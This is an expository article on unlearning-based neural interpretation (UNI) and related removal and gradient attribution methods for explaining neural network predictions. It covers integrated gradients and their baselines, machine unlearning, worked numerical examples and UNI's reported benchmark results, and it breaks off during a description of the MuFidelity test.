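# Unlearning-based neural interpretations and other ways to explain a network by removing what it has learned

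## What removing knowledge shows and what gradients show

Unlearning-based neural interpretation (UNI) is a method for explaining why a trained neural network gave a particular answer. *Unlearning-based Neural Interpretations* (Choi, Duplessis and Belongie, 2024) introduced it for image classifiers. UNI belongs to a loose group of methods that remove part of what a network has learned and measure how its predictions change. The part removed may be a property in the network's internal state, a set of weights, a step of written reasoning, an algorithm, or the influence of some training examples. The main alternative uses derivatives instead of removing anything, and takes less computation. UNI combines the two, using an unlearning step to set up a calculation with derivatives.

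A neural network is a long formula that turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into an output, such as a probability for each possible label. The formula contains adjustable numbers called weights, often millions or billions of them. The input passes through layers, each of which produces a list of numbers that the next layer takes in. These intermediate numbers are the network's internal representations of the input. They change with the input, while the weights stay fixed after training.

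Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce the loss, a single number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers on the training data. The gradient of the loss lists, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight rose by a tiny amount. Each training step uses the gradient to move every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. One can also compute the gradient of the network's output with respect to an image's pixels, which gives the rate at which the output would change if each pixel became slightly brighter.

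### The with-and-without comparison

Let $K$ be some piece of knowledge, and let $M$ be any measure of behaviour, such as the probability of a label or the accuracy on a test. Every removal method computes some version of

$$\text{dependence on } K = M(\text{network with } K) - M(\text{network without } K).$$

Suppose a classifier gives a photograph a 0.9 probability of showing a zebra, and 0.3 after a researcher paints out the stripes. The drop of 0.6 measures how much the prediction depends on the stripes.

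The reasoning is much older than neural networks. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) identify it with John Stuart Mill's method of difference and with what psychologists call a subtractive counterfactual, in which a person judges whether an event mattered by imagining that it hadn't happened. They show that 26 existing explanation methods all work by removing input features. In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) traces a similar idea from David Hume to the philosopher David Lewis. Under Lewis's 1973 definition, an event E causally depends on an event C if E would occur given C and would not occur without it.

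A researcher can remove information from a network in four places. The first is the input, where the researcher might cover part of an image with a grey square. The second is the internal representations, where the researcher overwrites some of the intermediate numbers while the network runs, for example with their average over many other inputs. The third is the weights, and changing or deleting these affects every later input too. The fourth is the training data, where the researcher leaves out some examples and trains the network again. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that research on input features, internal components and training data developed in separate communities that use largely the same techniques. However, covering a patch of one image measures how much one prediction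 uses that patch, while leaving out data measures what the network would have become without that data.

"Without $K$" also needs a definition, and the choice affects the answer. For an input feature, one can substitute a fixed value, average the output over plausible values, or train a separate model that never receives the feature. Covert and colleagues compared these methods on a model that predicts from 12 personal details whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Across 256 people, explanations that used fixed default values differed markedly from explanations that averaged over realistic ones. However, averaging over realistic values can make a feature look important even though the model never uses it. For example, if a model uses only height, shoe size still helps to predict the model's output when height is hidden.

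### Gradient attribution and saturation

An attribution is a score for how much each input feature, internal part or training example contributed to a prediction. Removal yields attributions directly, but an input with $d$ features needs at least on the order of $d$ extra runs of the network, one for each feature. A gradient attribution computes the scores from the derivative of the output with respect to whatever is being scored. Zhang and colleagues note that this takes only one or a few forward and backward passes through the network, however many features there are.

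The two approaches are related, because some gradient methods estimate the effect of removing an input. A common gradient attribution multiplies a feature's value $x_i$ by the derivative of the network's output $F(x)$ with respect to that feature, giving $x_i \cdot \partial F / \partial x_i$. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes this product as a first-order approximation of the change in output if the input were set to zero. The approximation extends the slope at $x$ in a straight line to zero, so it works well where the function is nearly linear over that distance and can fail badly elsewhere.

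Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-variable example of the failure:

$$f(x) = 1 - \max(0,\, 1 - x), \qquad x = 2.$$

The function rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ its derivative is 0, so the gradient attribution is 0, even though $x$ is the only variable and setting it to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0. This is an example of saturation, where the output is flat around the input, so the gradient is near zero even for a feature that matters. The same can happen when a network assigns an image's class a probability close to 1, since making a pixel slightly brighter adds almost nothing to that probability.

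Sundararajan and colleagues proposed Integrated Gradients (IG) as the remedy. IG needs a baseline, a reference input $x'$ that stands for "the features are absent". For images they used an all-black picture, and for text a vector of zeros in place of each word. IG then moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input, adds up the gradients along the way, and multiplies by the distance that each feature travelled:

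$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

Here $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the example, the baseline is 0 and the path passes through the points $2\alpha$. The derivative is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half, so the integral is 1/2. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which equals the drop that removal produced.

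The agreement is no accident. IG has a property called completeness, which says that the scores of all the features sum to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline:

$$\sum_i \text{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x').$$

Completeness forces IG and removal to give the same answer when there is a single feature, but with many features it fixes only the total of their scores, and the path determines how that total is divided among them. In practice, the integral is approximated by a sum over points on the path. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the sum within 5% of the integral, and advise checking the scores against the completeness total.

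IG's weakness is its dependence on the baseline. If a pixel is black in both the image and the baseline, then $x_i - x'_i = 0$ and the pixel scores zero, however much the network relies on it. A low output is not enough to make a baseline suitable. Sundararajan and colleagues observe that one can alter a picture of a microscope imperceptibly until its score for "elephant" is zero. Such a picture would be a poor baseline for explaining an elephant score, because the pixel scores could reflect the alterations as well as the input. Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues (2026), in *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients*, still list dependence on the baseline as the most notable practical limitation of IG. UNI is one attempt to let the network determine the baseline. Anyone who uses IG must therefore decide what a feature's absence should look like, just as someone who removes the feature must.

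### When removing one thing changes nothing

Removal has a blind spot as well. Take

$$f(a, b) = \max(a, b), \qquad a = b = 1.$$

The output is 1, and it stays at 1 if either $a$ or $b$ is set to 0, because the other input supplies it. Removing either input alone therefore gives a score of zero, although setting both to 0 lowers the output to 0. Testing one input at a time cannot detect that the function depends on the pair.

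Philosophers call this overdetermination, where several causes are each sufficient for the same effect. Mueller argues that interpretability research will systematically miss such causes because it relies on counterfactual tests. The equivalent in a network is redundancy. If a network holds the same knowledge in several places, removing one copy changes little. Finding out how much redundancy real networks contain takes experiments that remove their parts. Something similar may appear in the income model of Covert and colleagues. Scores from removing one feature at a time differed from those given by several other ways of combining the same tests, which they suspect is due to saturation when most features are still present.

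Gradients do not resolve the example, because the function has no single derivative where $a = b$. Raising $a$ slightly from such a point raises the output, but lowering it leaves the output unchanged. Every point on the IG path from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$ has this problem. A program that splits the derivative evenly gives each input a score of 1/2, and a program that assigns all of it to $a$ gives scores of 1 and 0. Both pairs of scores add up to the correct total, but the split between inputs depends on the software's convention.

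*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) describes a network whose output equals the sum of its two inputs up to 1, and stays at 1 for larger sums. When both inputs are 1, either input alone is enough to keep the output at 1, so setting the other to 0 changes nothing. The gradient is also zero for both inputs, so single removals and the plain gradient both fail to credit either input. Integrated gradients (IG) from a baseline of $(0, 0)$ does better. The slope for each input is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the rest, so each input scores 1/2, and the scores add up to the full change of 1.

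Removing features in combination can recover the same answer. The Shapley value, borrowed from game theory, adds the features one by one in every possible order and averages what each contributes when it is added. For $\max(a, b)$, whichever input comes first contributes 1 and the other contributes 0, so each averages 1/2. The method can require a lot of computation, since $n$ features have $2^n$ subsets. People also disagree about whether an even split is right. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 3$, IG from zero assigns the whole output to $x_1$, while the Shapley method assigns half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer over the other seems "somewhat subjective".

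A large drop in performance after a clean removal is therefore good evidence that the network depended on $K$, but finding no drop is only weak evidence that it did not, unless the researcher has reason to think the network held only one copy of $K$.

### Unlearning and retraining

A researcher can easily remove a pixel because its location is known, but knowledge has no such location in a network's weights. Unlearning removes chosen knowledge by changing a trained network's weights, without retraining it from scratch. The term dates back to Cao and Yang (2015). *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) traces most of the early work to privacy law, particularly the European "right to be forgotten". Researchers began using unlearning to explain networks later.

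*Causal Routing for Unlearning* (2026) gives the standard definitions. Let $\mathcal{D}$ be the training data and $\mathcal{A}$ the training procedure, so that the original weights are $\theta_0 = \mathcal{A}(\mathcal{D})$. The forget set $\mathcal{D}_f$ is the data whose influence is to be removed, and the retain set $\mathcal{D}_r$ is everything else. Retraining means training from the beginning on the retain set alone, which gives the weights $\mathcal{A}(\mathcal{D}_r)$. This is perfect deletion by definition, but it takes a great deal of computation for a large network. Unlearning starts from $\theta_0$ and tries to reach a similar result with much less computation. Researchers disagree about how close it gets.

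The simplest unlearning method runs training backwards on the forget set. Ordinary training subtracts the gradient of the loss in order to reduce the loss. Gradient ascent adds it:

$$\theta_1 = \theta_0 + \eta\, g_f, \qquad g_f = \nabla_\theta L(\theta_0; \mathcal{D}_f),$$

where $L(\theta_0; \mathcal{D}_f)$ is the loss on the forget set and $\eta$ is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. After the step, the network does worse on the data it is supposed to forget. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) lists this method under the name NegGrad and notes that researchers sometimes add a term for the retain set, to limit the damage elsewhere. UNI takes a single ascent step, with the gradient scaled to length 1.

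Unlearning also relies on gradients, but it uses different ones for a different purpose. A gradient attribution method differentiates the output with respect to the input and reports the derivative as the explanation. Unlearning by gradient ascent differentiates the loss with respect to the weights and uses the derivative only as a direction for updating them. The explanation then comes from comparing the changed network's behaviour with the original's.

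Even a perfect deletion of training examples does not always change how a network responds to them. Triantafillou and colleagues use the example of a cat photograph mislabelled "chair". A network trained on it may reproduce the wrong label, and a network trained without it would not, so deletion changes the answer. If the deleted examples are instead a few ordinary, correctly labelled cats, and thousands of others remain, a retrained network will still recognise the deleted ones because it learned about cats from the rest. Triantafillou and colleagues propose the word "untraining" for removing the influence of particular examples, and would keep "unlearning" for removing the whole concept that the examples represent. Few researchers have adopted the distinction so far, but readers of an explanation based on deletion need to know which of the two the experimenter attempted. An experiment that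 deletes ten cat photographs and finds no change has measured the network's dependence on those ten photographs, and provides little evidence about its dependence on the concept of a cat.

### Three checks on a removal

The with-and-without comparison assumes that the two networks differ only in $K$. Removing pixels from an input comes close to changing only what was intended, but removing knowledge from weights rarely does, so a removal experiment needs three checks before its result can be interpreted.

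The efficacy of a removal is the degree to which it removed $K$. Wrong answers on the forget set are a poor test of efficacy, since a network retrained without that set would often still get those examples right. A network might also stop producing an answer while its internal representations still carry the information. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* assesses unlearning through those representations.

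Specificity is the extent to which unlearning leaves everything but the removed knowledge unchanged. Gradient ascent on the forget set can reduce it. Let $g_r$ be the gradient of the loss on the retain set. One ascent step changes that loss by approximately $\eta\, (g_f \cdot g_r)$, where the dot product is positive if the two gradients point in similar directions. The more the forget set and the retain set have in common, the more a step that harms performance on the first also harms performance on the second. *UNO* (2025), which proposes an unlearning method for generative models, describes this risk to retained knowledge.

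Unlearning may lower a network's accuracy simply because it changes the weights, and an equally large random change might have had the same effect. Sundararajan and colleagues raise a similar concern about inputs. When a researcher scrambles the most important pixels, the score may fall simply because the network has never seen such a strange image. Suppose accuracy on arithmetic drops from 90% to 60% after a researcher unlearns a set of addition problems. If random weight changes of the same size lower it to 62% on average, the network was fragile, and the experiment has shown almost nothing about addition. If they lower it only to 89%, fragility is no longer a good explanation.

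Even then, a random weight change is a lenient control. In a network with millions of weights, a random direction is almost certain to be nearly perpendicular to the gradient, so a small random step barely changes the loss, while a gradient ascent step raises it as steeply as possible. Unlearning an unrelated forget set, with a weight change of the same size, is a stricter control.

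## How unlearning-based neural interpretations work

UNI uses unlearning only to choose a baseline, then runs an otherwise ordinary IG calculation on the original network. Choi and colleagues designed the method because they believe the usual baselines distort the scores. They presented it in a talk at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations.

### What fixed baselines hide

People who apply IG to images usually use one kind of baseline for every image. Common choices are a black image, a blurred copy of the input and random noise. Sundararajan and colleagues thought that black and noise both convey an absence of objects, but leaned towards black because it may give cleaner visualizations of edges.

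A network may rely on black as a colour, though. The factor $x_i - x'_i$ in IG, which gives a pixel no score if it matches the baseline exactly, also shrinks the scores of pixels that nearly match. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1, and two pixels with brightness 0.80 and 0.02 have the same average gradient along the path. With a black baseline, the bright pixel's score is 40 times as large as the dark one's.

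*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives the example of a black camera, but the same error would matter more in medicine. *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (2020) rejects the black baseline for images of skin cancer, because black is strongly associated with melanoma and the baseline would give the lesion itself almost no importance. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) points out that a constant baseline of any colour makes pixels of that colour unimportant by definition.

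Blurred and noisy baselines have other problems. Blurring barely changes a region that is already smooth, so $x_i - x'_i$ is close to zero there and the scores are small. With a noise baseline, both the difference and the scores vary randomly from pixel to pixel. A blurred image also may not represent an absence. Choi and colleagues note that a network whose training included blurred images can be at least as confident about a blurred image as about a sharp one.

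They demonstrate these problems on ImageNet-C, a collection of photographs with added blur, noise and other corruptions. On photographs with altered brightness or saturation, IG with a black baseline missed dark parts of the object, including a boat's hull, the top of a boot, a butterfly's wings and a black jacket. On blurred photographs, IG with a blurred baseline picked out no meaningful features. On noisy photographs, IG with a noise baseline gave very different scores to neighbouring pixels of the same object. Choi and colleagues show only example pictures and don't measure how often each failure occurs. They also describe this bias as overlooked, which is too strong, because *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020), which they cite, had already examined the assumptions behind each choice of baseline.

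One earlier remedy, expected gradients, averages the scores over many baselines taken from a dataset, so that no single colour always scores zero. Another is to build a realistic version of the input that lacks only the thing in question. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) includes a proof that if the baseline is the same medical image without the disease, IG gives non-zero scores only to the diseased areas. Here the factor $x_i - x'_i$ helps, because it is zero everywhere else. But nobody has the perfect disease-free image, so a second model has to generate an approximation. Choi and colleagues wanted a baseline that fits each image but comes from the classifier alone.

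### The algorithm

Let $F(x; \theta)$ be the list of probabilities that a network with weights $\theta$ assigns to the possible classes for an image $x$, and let $F_c$ be the probability of the class to be explained. UNI starts with one step of gradient ascent on the loss $\mathcal{L}$ for that image and its label $y$:

$$\hat\theta = \theta + \eta\, \frac{\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(F_c(x;\theta), y)}{\lVert \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(F_c(x;\theta), y) \rVert}.$$

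The forget set is a single image, and there is no retain set. The image doesn't have to come from the training data, and in fact Choi and colleagues explain predictions on test images. The unlearning step is therefore meant only to make the network worse on this image, not to reproduce the result of retraining.

Dividing by the length of the gradient, written $\lVert \cdot \rVert$, makes the weights move a distance of $\eta$ every time. Without this, the step would be tiny for the images that the network classifies most confidently, because the gradient of the loss shrinks as the probability of the right label approaches 1. In a network with ten million weights, a step of length 1 spread evenly across them changes each weight by only about 0.0003.

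The algorithm now runs the unlearned network on the unchanged image and obtains a new list of probabilities, $F(x; \hat\theta)$. It uses this list as a target, and searches for a small change $\delta$ to the image that makes the *original* network produce the same list. The mismatch to be reduced is

$$\mathcal{C}(\delta) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(F(x;\hat\theta)\,\Vert\,F(x+\delta;\theta)\big), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\Vert\, Q) = \sum_k P_k \log \frac{P_k}{Q_k}.$$

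$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two lists of probabilities are identical and positive otherwise. The search runs for $T$ rounds. Each round moves $\delta$ a little way in the direction that reduces the mismatch, and then rescales it to a fixed length $\varepsilon$:

$$\delta \leftarrow \delta - \mu \nabla_\delta \mathcal{C}, \qquad \delta \leftarrow \varepsilon\, \frac{\delta}{\lVert \delta \rVert}.$$

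This is a variant of projected gradient descent, which attackers use to find tiny image changes that fool a classifier. The usual version shortens $\delta$ only when it exceeds the permitted length. UNI resets the length to a user-chosen $\varepsilon$ in every round, so the search determines only the direction of the change. The baseline is then $x' = x + \delta$.

The rest is IG with the integral replaced by a sum over $B$ points:

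$$A_i^{\mathrm{UNI}}(x) = \frac{x_i - x'_i}{B} \sum_{k=1}^{B} \frac{\partial F_c}{\partial x_i}\Big(x' + \tfrac{k}{B}(x - x');\, \theta\Big).$$

The algorithm computes all of these gradients with the original weights $\theta$. It uses the changed weights $\hat\theta$ only to compute the target, which is a single list of probabilities. The scores divide up the difference $F_c(x; \theta) - F_c(x'; \theta)$ between two inputs to the same network. They don't measure what the network lost in the unlearning step, so a high score doesn't mean that the network forgot that pixel.

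Choi and colleagues used these settings unless they stated otherwise:

| Symbol | Meaning | Default |
|---|---|---|
| $\eta$ | length of the unlearning step | 1 |
| $T$ | rounds of the search for a baseline | 10 |
| $\varepsilon$ | distance between baseline and input | 0.25 |
| $\mu$ | step size of the search | 0.1 |
| $B$ | points on the path | 15 |

With these values, explaining one image takes 26 gradient calculations: one for the weights, ten for the search and fifteen for the path.

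An $\varepsilon$ of 0.25 keeps the baseline extremely close to the image. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for ImageNet classifiers, contains about 150,000 brightness values. If the change were spread evenly over them, each would move by about 0.0006 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is about a sixth of the smallest difference an ordinary image file can record. Even so, confidence fell by an average of roughly 70% to 95%, depending on which of the six networks was tested.

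### What the path should look like

Choi and colleagues want a short path from the baseline to the input, with little curvature and with the network's confidence rising steadily along it.

They argue for a short path because features should appear gradually between the baseline and the input, which is implausible if the two are far apart. Long paths also leave the region covered by the training data. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes this problem for the all-zero baseline, where the early part of the path can cross inputs unlike any in the training data. Training did not constrain the gradients at those inputs, but they count towards the scores like the others.

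A nearby baseline also has a technical advantage. Many image networks are piecewise linear, meaning that the input space divides into regions and the output is a linear function within each region. Some scores depend only on the linear function around the input. Choi and colleagues cite a proof by Suraj Srinivas and François Fleuret that such scores can satisfy completeness only if the baseline lies in the same connected region as the input. A nearby baseline is more likely to meet this condition, although the algorithm doesn't check this.

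Curvature matters because a sum over a few points represents the integral badly if the gradient changes quickly along the path. For each feature, the error is at most

$$\frac{M\, \lVert x - x' \rVert^2}{2B},$$

where $M$ is the largest curvature of $F_c$ on the path. The bound holds if $M$ measures curvature per unit of distance in the input. The paper instead defines $M$ through derivatives with respect to the position $\alpha$ along the path, which already include the distance, so its formula counts the distance too many times.

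Doubling the number of points halves the bound, and halving the distance divides it by four. For a 224-by-224 picture in which every value is 0.5, a black baseline is about 194 units away. At equal curvature, the bound for UNI's distance of 0.25 is about 600,000 times smaller. This compares worst cases, and IG's errors in practice may differ by far less. Low curvature around the path also means that a slight change to the image changes the gradients, and so the scores, only slightly.

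The scores are easier to interpret when confidence rises along the whole path from baseline to input. If the baseline lacks the evidence for a class and the input contains it, adding the evidence should raise $F_c$ throughout. Suppose instead that confidence starts at 0.2, climbs to 0.9 and falls to 0.6 at the input. The scores add up to 0.4, but this total combines a rise of 0.7 with a fall of 0.3, and a pixel that drove both may score near zero. According to earlier work that Choi and colleagues cite, IG with a black baseline has this problem, because the highest and lowest confidence can lie partway along the path instead of at its ends.

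The algorithm enforces only the first of these properties, by fixing the distance at $\varepsilon$. It doesn't test for curvature or for falling confidence. A smooth function is nearly straight over a short enough distance, so a short path makes the other two properties likely, but experiments are needed to check whether they hold for real networks.

Choi and colleagues illustrate the idea with a model made of three bell-shaped (Gaussian) bumps. They fit the position and height of each bump to the points (1, 1), (2, 5) and (4, 3), then take one gradient-ascent step on the point (2, 5). The original model reaches the lower, unlearned value at four inputs, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$. Keeping the baseline close rules out $c$ and $d$. To decide between $a$ and $b$, they match the output of each bump separately rather than only the total. They want a baseline at which two of the bumps play no role,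 which rules out $a$ and leaves $b$. The path from $b$ is short and rises steadily, while the path from a random baseline is long, goes up and down, and crosses several stretches of high curvature.

This is also why UNI matches the whole list of probabilities and not just $F_c$. Suppose unlearning lowers "zebra" from 0.9 to 0.6 and raises "horse" to 0.35. Making the picture resemble a truck could also lower "zebra" to 0.6, but the resulting probabilities would have a large KL divergence from the target.

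### A worked example

A network with two weights is small enough to follow by hand. Let

$$F(a, b) = \sigma(2a + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}},$$

be the probability of a class for an input with two features. At the input $(1, 1)$, the network gives $\sigma(3) = 0.953$.

The loss is $-\log F$, and its gradient with respect to the two weights is $(-0.047, -0.047)$. Its length is only 0.067 because the network is already confident. Scaling the gradient to length 1 gives $(-0.707, -0.707)$, and the ascent step turns the weights $(2, 1)$ into $(1.293, 0.293)$. The unlearned network gives the same input a probability of $\sigma(1.586) = 0.830$, which is the target. Without the scaling, the step would have lowered the probability only to 0.948.

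The original network outputs 0.830 at every input where $2a + b = 1.586$. These inputs form a line, and the point on it nearest to $(1, 1)$ is $(0.434, 0.717)$, which is 0.632 away. Setting $\varepsilon = 0.632$ lets the search reach that point, which reduces the KL divergence from 0.103 to 0.

From this baseline to the input, $a$ rises by 0.566 and $b$ by 0.283. Because the weights are 2 and 1, $a$ contributes $2 \times 0.566 = 1.131$ to the increase in $2a + b$, and $b$ contributes 0.283, a ratio of 4:1. $F$ rises by $0.953 - 0.830 = 0.123$, and dividing this change in the same ratio gives $a$ a score of about 0.098 and $b$ a score of about 0.025.

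IG with a baseline of $(0, 0)$ gives scores of 0.302 and 0.151, a different ratio of 2:1. Both features travel a distance of 1, so only their weights separate them. UNI in effect counts the weight twice, because the network responds twice as strongly to $a$ as to $b$, and so the search also moves $a$ twice as far.

In the same example, approximating the integral with 15 points gives scores that add up to 0.118 instead of 0.123, and the score for $a$ is too low by 0.0036. The largest curvature on the path is 0.466 and the squared distance is 0.4, so the bound allows an integration error of up to 0.0062.

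With the default $\varepsilon$ of 0.25, the search would stop well short of the target, at a baseline of $(0.776, 0.888)$, where the original network still outputs 0.920. The scores would shrink to 0.026 and 0.007, but their ratio would still be 4:1.

### Squared gradients and evidence against a class

The double counting isn't peculiar to this example. Let $g$ be the gradient of $F_c$ at the input, and suppose that the search moves the image directly against it, so that $x' = x - s g$ for some positive number $s$. Then $x_i - x'_i = s g_i$. If the gradient keeps roughly the same direction along the short path, the average gradient for feature $i$ is also proportional to $g_i$. The score is the product of the two, and completeness fixes the total:

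$$A_i \approx \frac{g_i^2}{\sum_j g_j^2}\,\big(F_c(x) - F_c(x')\big).$$

A feature with ten times the gradient of another therefore gets a score a hundred times as large. This should make the pictures look cleaner, because weak responses nearly disappear.

With only two classes, a search that starts from the input follows the gradient exactly. With more classes, it usually follows a somewhat different direction. Let $z_k$ be the raw score, or logit, that the network computes for class $k$ before converting all the scores into probabilities. Differentiating the KL divergence at $\delta = 0$ shows that the first round of the search makes

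$$x - x' \;\propto\; \nabla z_c - \sum_{k \neq c} q_k \nabla z_k, \qquad \text{while} \qquad g \;\propto\; \nabla z_c - \sum_{k \neq c} r_k \nabla z_k.$$

Here $q_k$ is the fraction of class $c$'s lost probability that goes to class $k$ in the unlearning step, and $r_k$ is class $k$'s share of the probability outside class $c$ before that step. The two directions coincide if unlearning distributes the lost probability in proportion to these existing shares. If most of it goes to a few classes that previously had low probability, the directions differ and the squared-gradient formula becomes less accurate.

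Too large an $\varepsilon$ can also break the pattern. In the worked example with $\varepsilon = 1$, two inputs at that distance match the target exactly. One would assign 31% of the total to $a$ and 69% to $b$, and the other 129% to $a$ and −29% to $b$. A search's starting point determines which input it finds, and the published algorithm doesn't specify a starting point.

Squaring removes the sign of the gradient, so evidence against a class is hard to show. Suppose the network is instead $F(a, b) = \sigma(2a - b)$, with the input still at $(1, 1)$. Raising $b$ now lowers the output, so $b$ counts against the class. IG from $(0, 0)$ reflects this, with scores of 0.462 for $a$ and −0.231 for $b$. The same unlearning step as before lowers the output from 0.731 to 0.398, and the nearest matching input is $(0.434, 1.283)$. The search has increased $b$ because that also makes the class less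 likely. Going from this baseline back to the input therefore lowers $b$ and raises the output, so UNI gives both features positive scores, 0.267 for $a$ and 0.067 for $b$.

The positive score for $b$ is correct if it is read as saying that the output is higher with $b$ at 1 than at 1.283, but most people would read a highlighted pixel differently. Choi and colleagues define a negative score as a sign that removing the pixel would raise the probability of the class, but their method produces almost no negative scores when the search follows the gradient.

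An older technique called sensitivity analysis, which uses the squared derivative as the score, drew a similar criticism. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) observes that it shows what makes an image more or less a car, rather than what makes it a car. *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP* (2016) notes that the squared derivatives sum to a quantity with no direct relation to the amount of evidence for a class. UNI avoids this second criticism because its scores sum to a difference in the network's output. The first criticism still applies to how UNI divides that difference among the features.

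Some researchers square the gradient on purpose. In *IDGI*, Yang, Wang and Bilgic (2023) split each small step of an IG path into a part along the gradient and a part at right angles to it. Moving at right angles doesn't change the output, so they treat the scores from that part as noise and discard them. What remains for feature $i$ is $g_i^2\, d / (g \cdot g)$, where $d$ is the change in output over the step. This is the same formula as above, applied step by step. They see it as an advantage that contributions on a steadily rising path all have the same sign and so cannot cancel. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) also credits this weighting with suppressing noise. Losing the sign may be acceptable to someone who wants to know which pixels the output is most sensitive to, but someone asking why a network almost chose another class needs the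 negative scores.

*IG2* (2024) builds its path by changing the input so that the network's internal representation of it approaches that of a reference image from another class. Each score multiplies the gradient of the prediction by the gradient that guided the path, rather than squaring either one. Because the two gradients come from different objectives, their signs can differ, so a feature can receive a negative score.

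Under the squared-gradient formula, a feature's own value affects its score only through the gradient. UNI therefore avoids the bias against dark pixels, because a black pixel scores as much as a white one with the same gradient. The algorithm has no step that keeps brightness within its normal range, so a black pixel may even become darker than black in the baseline. The same property is less desirable for features such as counts, where zero means that something is absent, than for pixels, where zero is just a colour. For example, $b$ in the first network, $\sigma(2a + b)$, could count how often a word occurs in a message. At the input $(1, 0)$, IG from zero gives $b$ a score of zero because the word isn't there, but UNI gives it a fifth of the total because the search lowers $b$ to −0.2.

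### The extension to language models

In an appendix, Choi and colleagues adapt UNI to language models, which predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. Here they score activations, the numbers that make up the internal representations, instead of pixels. The standard removal method is activation patching. It runs the model on a text $x$, replaces one activation $e$ with the value that it has for a baseline $x'$, and records the change in output:

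$$A_e^{\mathrm{ACT}}(x) = F(x \mid e = e(x')) - F(x).$$

$F$ is usually the logit of the word that the model considers most likely. Because every activation needs its own run, researchers often use attribution patching, which estimates all the effects at once from a gradient. The UNI version is

$$A_e^{\mathrm{UNI\text{-}ATTR}}(x) = \big(e(x) - e(x')\big)^{\!\top}\, \nabla_e F(x'), \qquad x' = \mathrm{UNI}(x).$$

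The search cannot change a word slightly, so it changes the word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word inside the model. Strictly, the formula estimates the reverse of the patch above, because it starts from the baseline and restores the original activation. It uses a single gradient at the baseline, where the output may be less saturated than at the original text, and extends that slope in a straight line to the original activation, rather than summing over a path.

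## How that method scores against gradient attributions

Choi and colleagues tested UNI on six networks already trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Four (ResNet-18, VGG-16, EfficientNet-v2-small and ConvNeXt-Tiny) are convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image. The other two, ViT-B/16 and Swin-Tiny, are transformers, which cut the image into patches and combine information between them.

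*Unlearning-based Neural Interpretations* compares UNI with IG and five other methods. BlurIG follows a path from a blurred copy of the image to the sharp one, and Guided IG adapts its path to the network as it goes. DeepLIFT compares each unit's activity with its activity for a baseline. Guided backpropagation uses no baseline and computes the gradient layer by layer, discarding negative values. Adversarial Gradient Integration (AGI) starts from an altered image that the network misclassifies, which makes it the method most similar to UNI.

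UNI came first in most of the tests, but several of them give high scores to any baseline very close to the image, whether or not unlearning produced it.

### Confidence along the path

Path monotonicity measures how steadily the network's confidence rises from the baseline to the input, using the Spearman rank correlation between confidence and position on the path. The score is 1 if confidence rises at every step, −1 if it falls at every step, and near 0 if there is no trend. UNI averaged 0.89 to 0.99 across the six networks, compared with 0.28 to 0.88 for IG, 0.27 to 0.88 for BlurIG and 0.38 to 0.46 for Guided IG.

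Because UNI's path is so short, the function is nearly linear along it, and a baseline with lower confidence than the input almost guarantees a high score. Any other small change that lowers confidence should score about as high. The comparison methods start from baselines much further from the input, so confidence can rise and fall along their paths.

Choi and colleagues also cite these scores as evidence that UNI's paths have low curvature, but a rank correlation cannot measure curvature. If confidence goes 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 along one path and 0.1, 0.11, 0.12, 0.13, 0.9 along another, both paths score 1, although the second is nearly flat until a sudden jump. Choi and colleagues say in their introduction that they will measure curvature before and after unlearning, but their results contain only rank correlations and plots of confidence.

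UNI's paths sometimes fail. On ViT-B/16 the average score is 0.89, with a spread (presumably a standard deviation) of 0.396. No score can exceed 1, so a spread that wide around such a high average means at least one image scored below −0.4. On that image, the model's confidence mostly fell along the path to the input.

Another test varied $B$, the number of points on the path. UNI's pictures looked much the same with 1, 15 and 30 points, which Choi and colleagues count as stability. But with $B = 1$, the only point in the sum is the input itself, so each score is $x_i - x'_i$ times the gradient at the input. If that gives the same picture, UNI's path adds very little, and UNI is not correcting for saturation the way IG does.

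### Removing and restoring pixels

The next tests compare the scores with what happens when pixels disappear. MuFidelity picks a random quarter of the pixels, replaces them with a neutral value, and records how far confidence falls. It repeats this for many random subsets $S$ and correlates the falls with the total score of the pixels that it replaced:

$$\mu = \operatorname*{corr}_{S}\Big(\sum_{i \in S} A_i(x),\;\; F_c(x) - F_c\big(x \text{ with } S \text{ replaced}\big)\Big).$$

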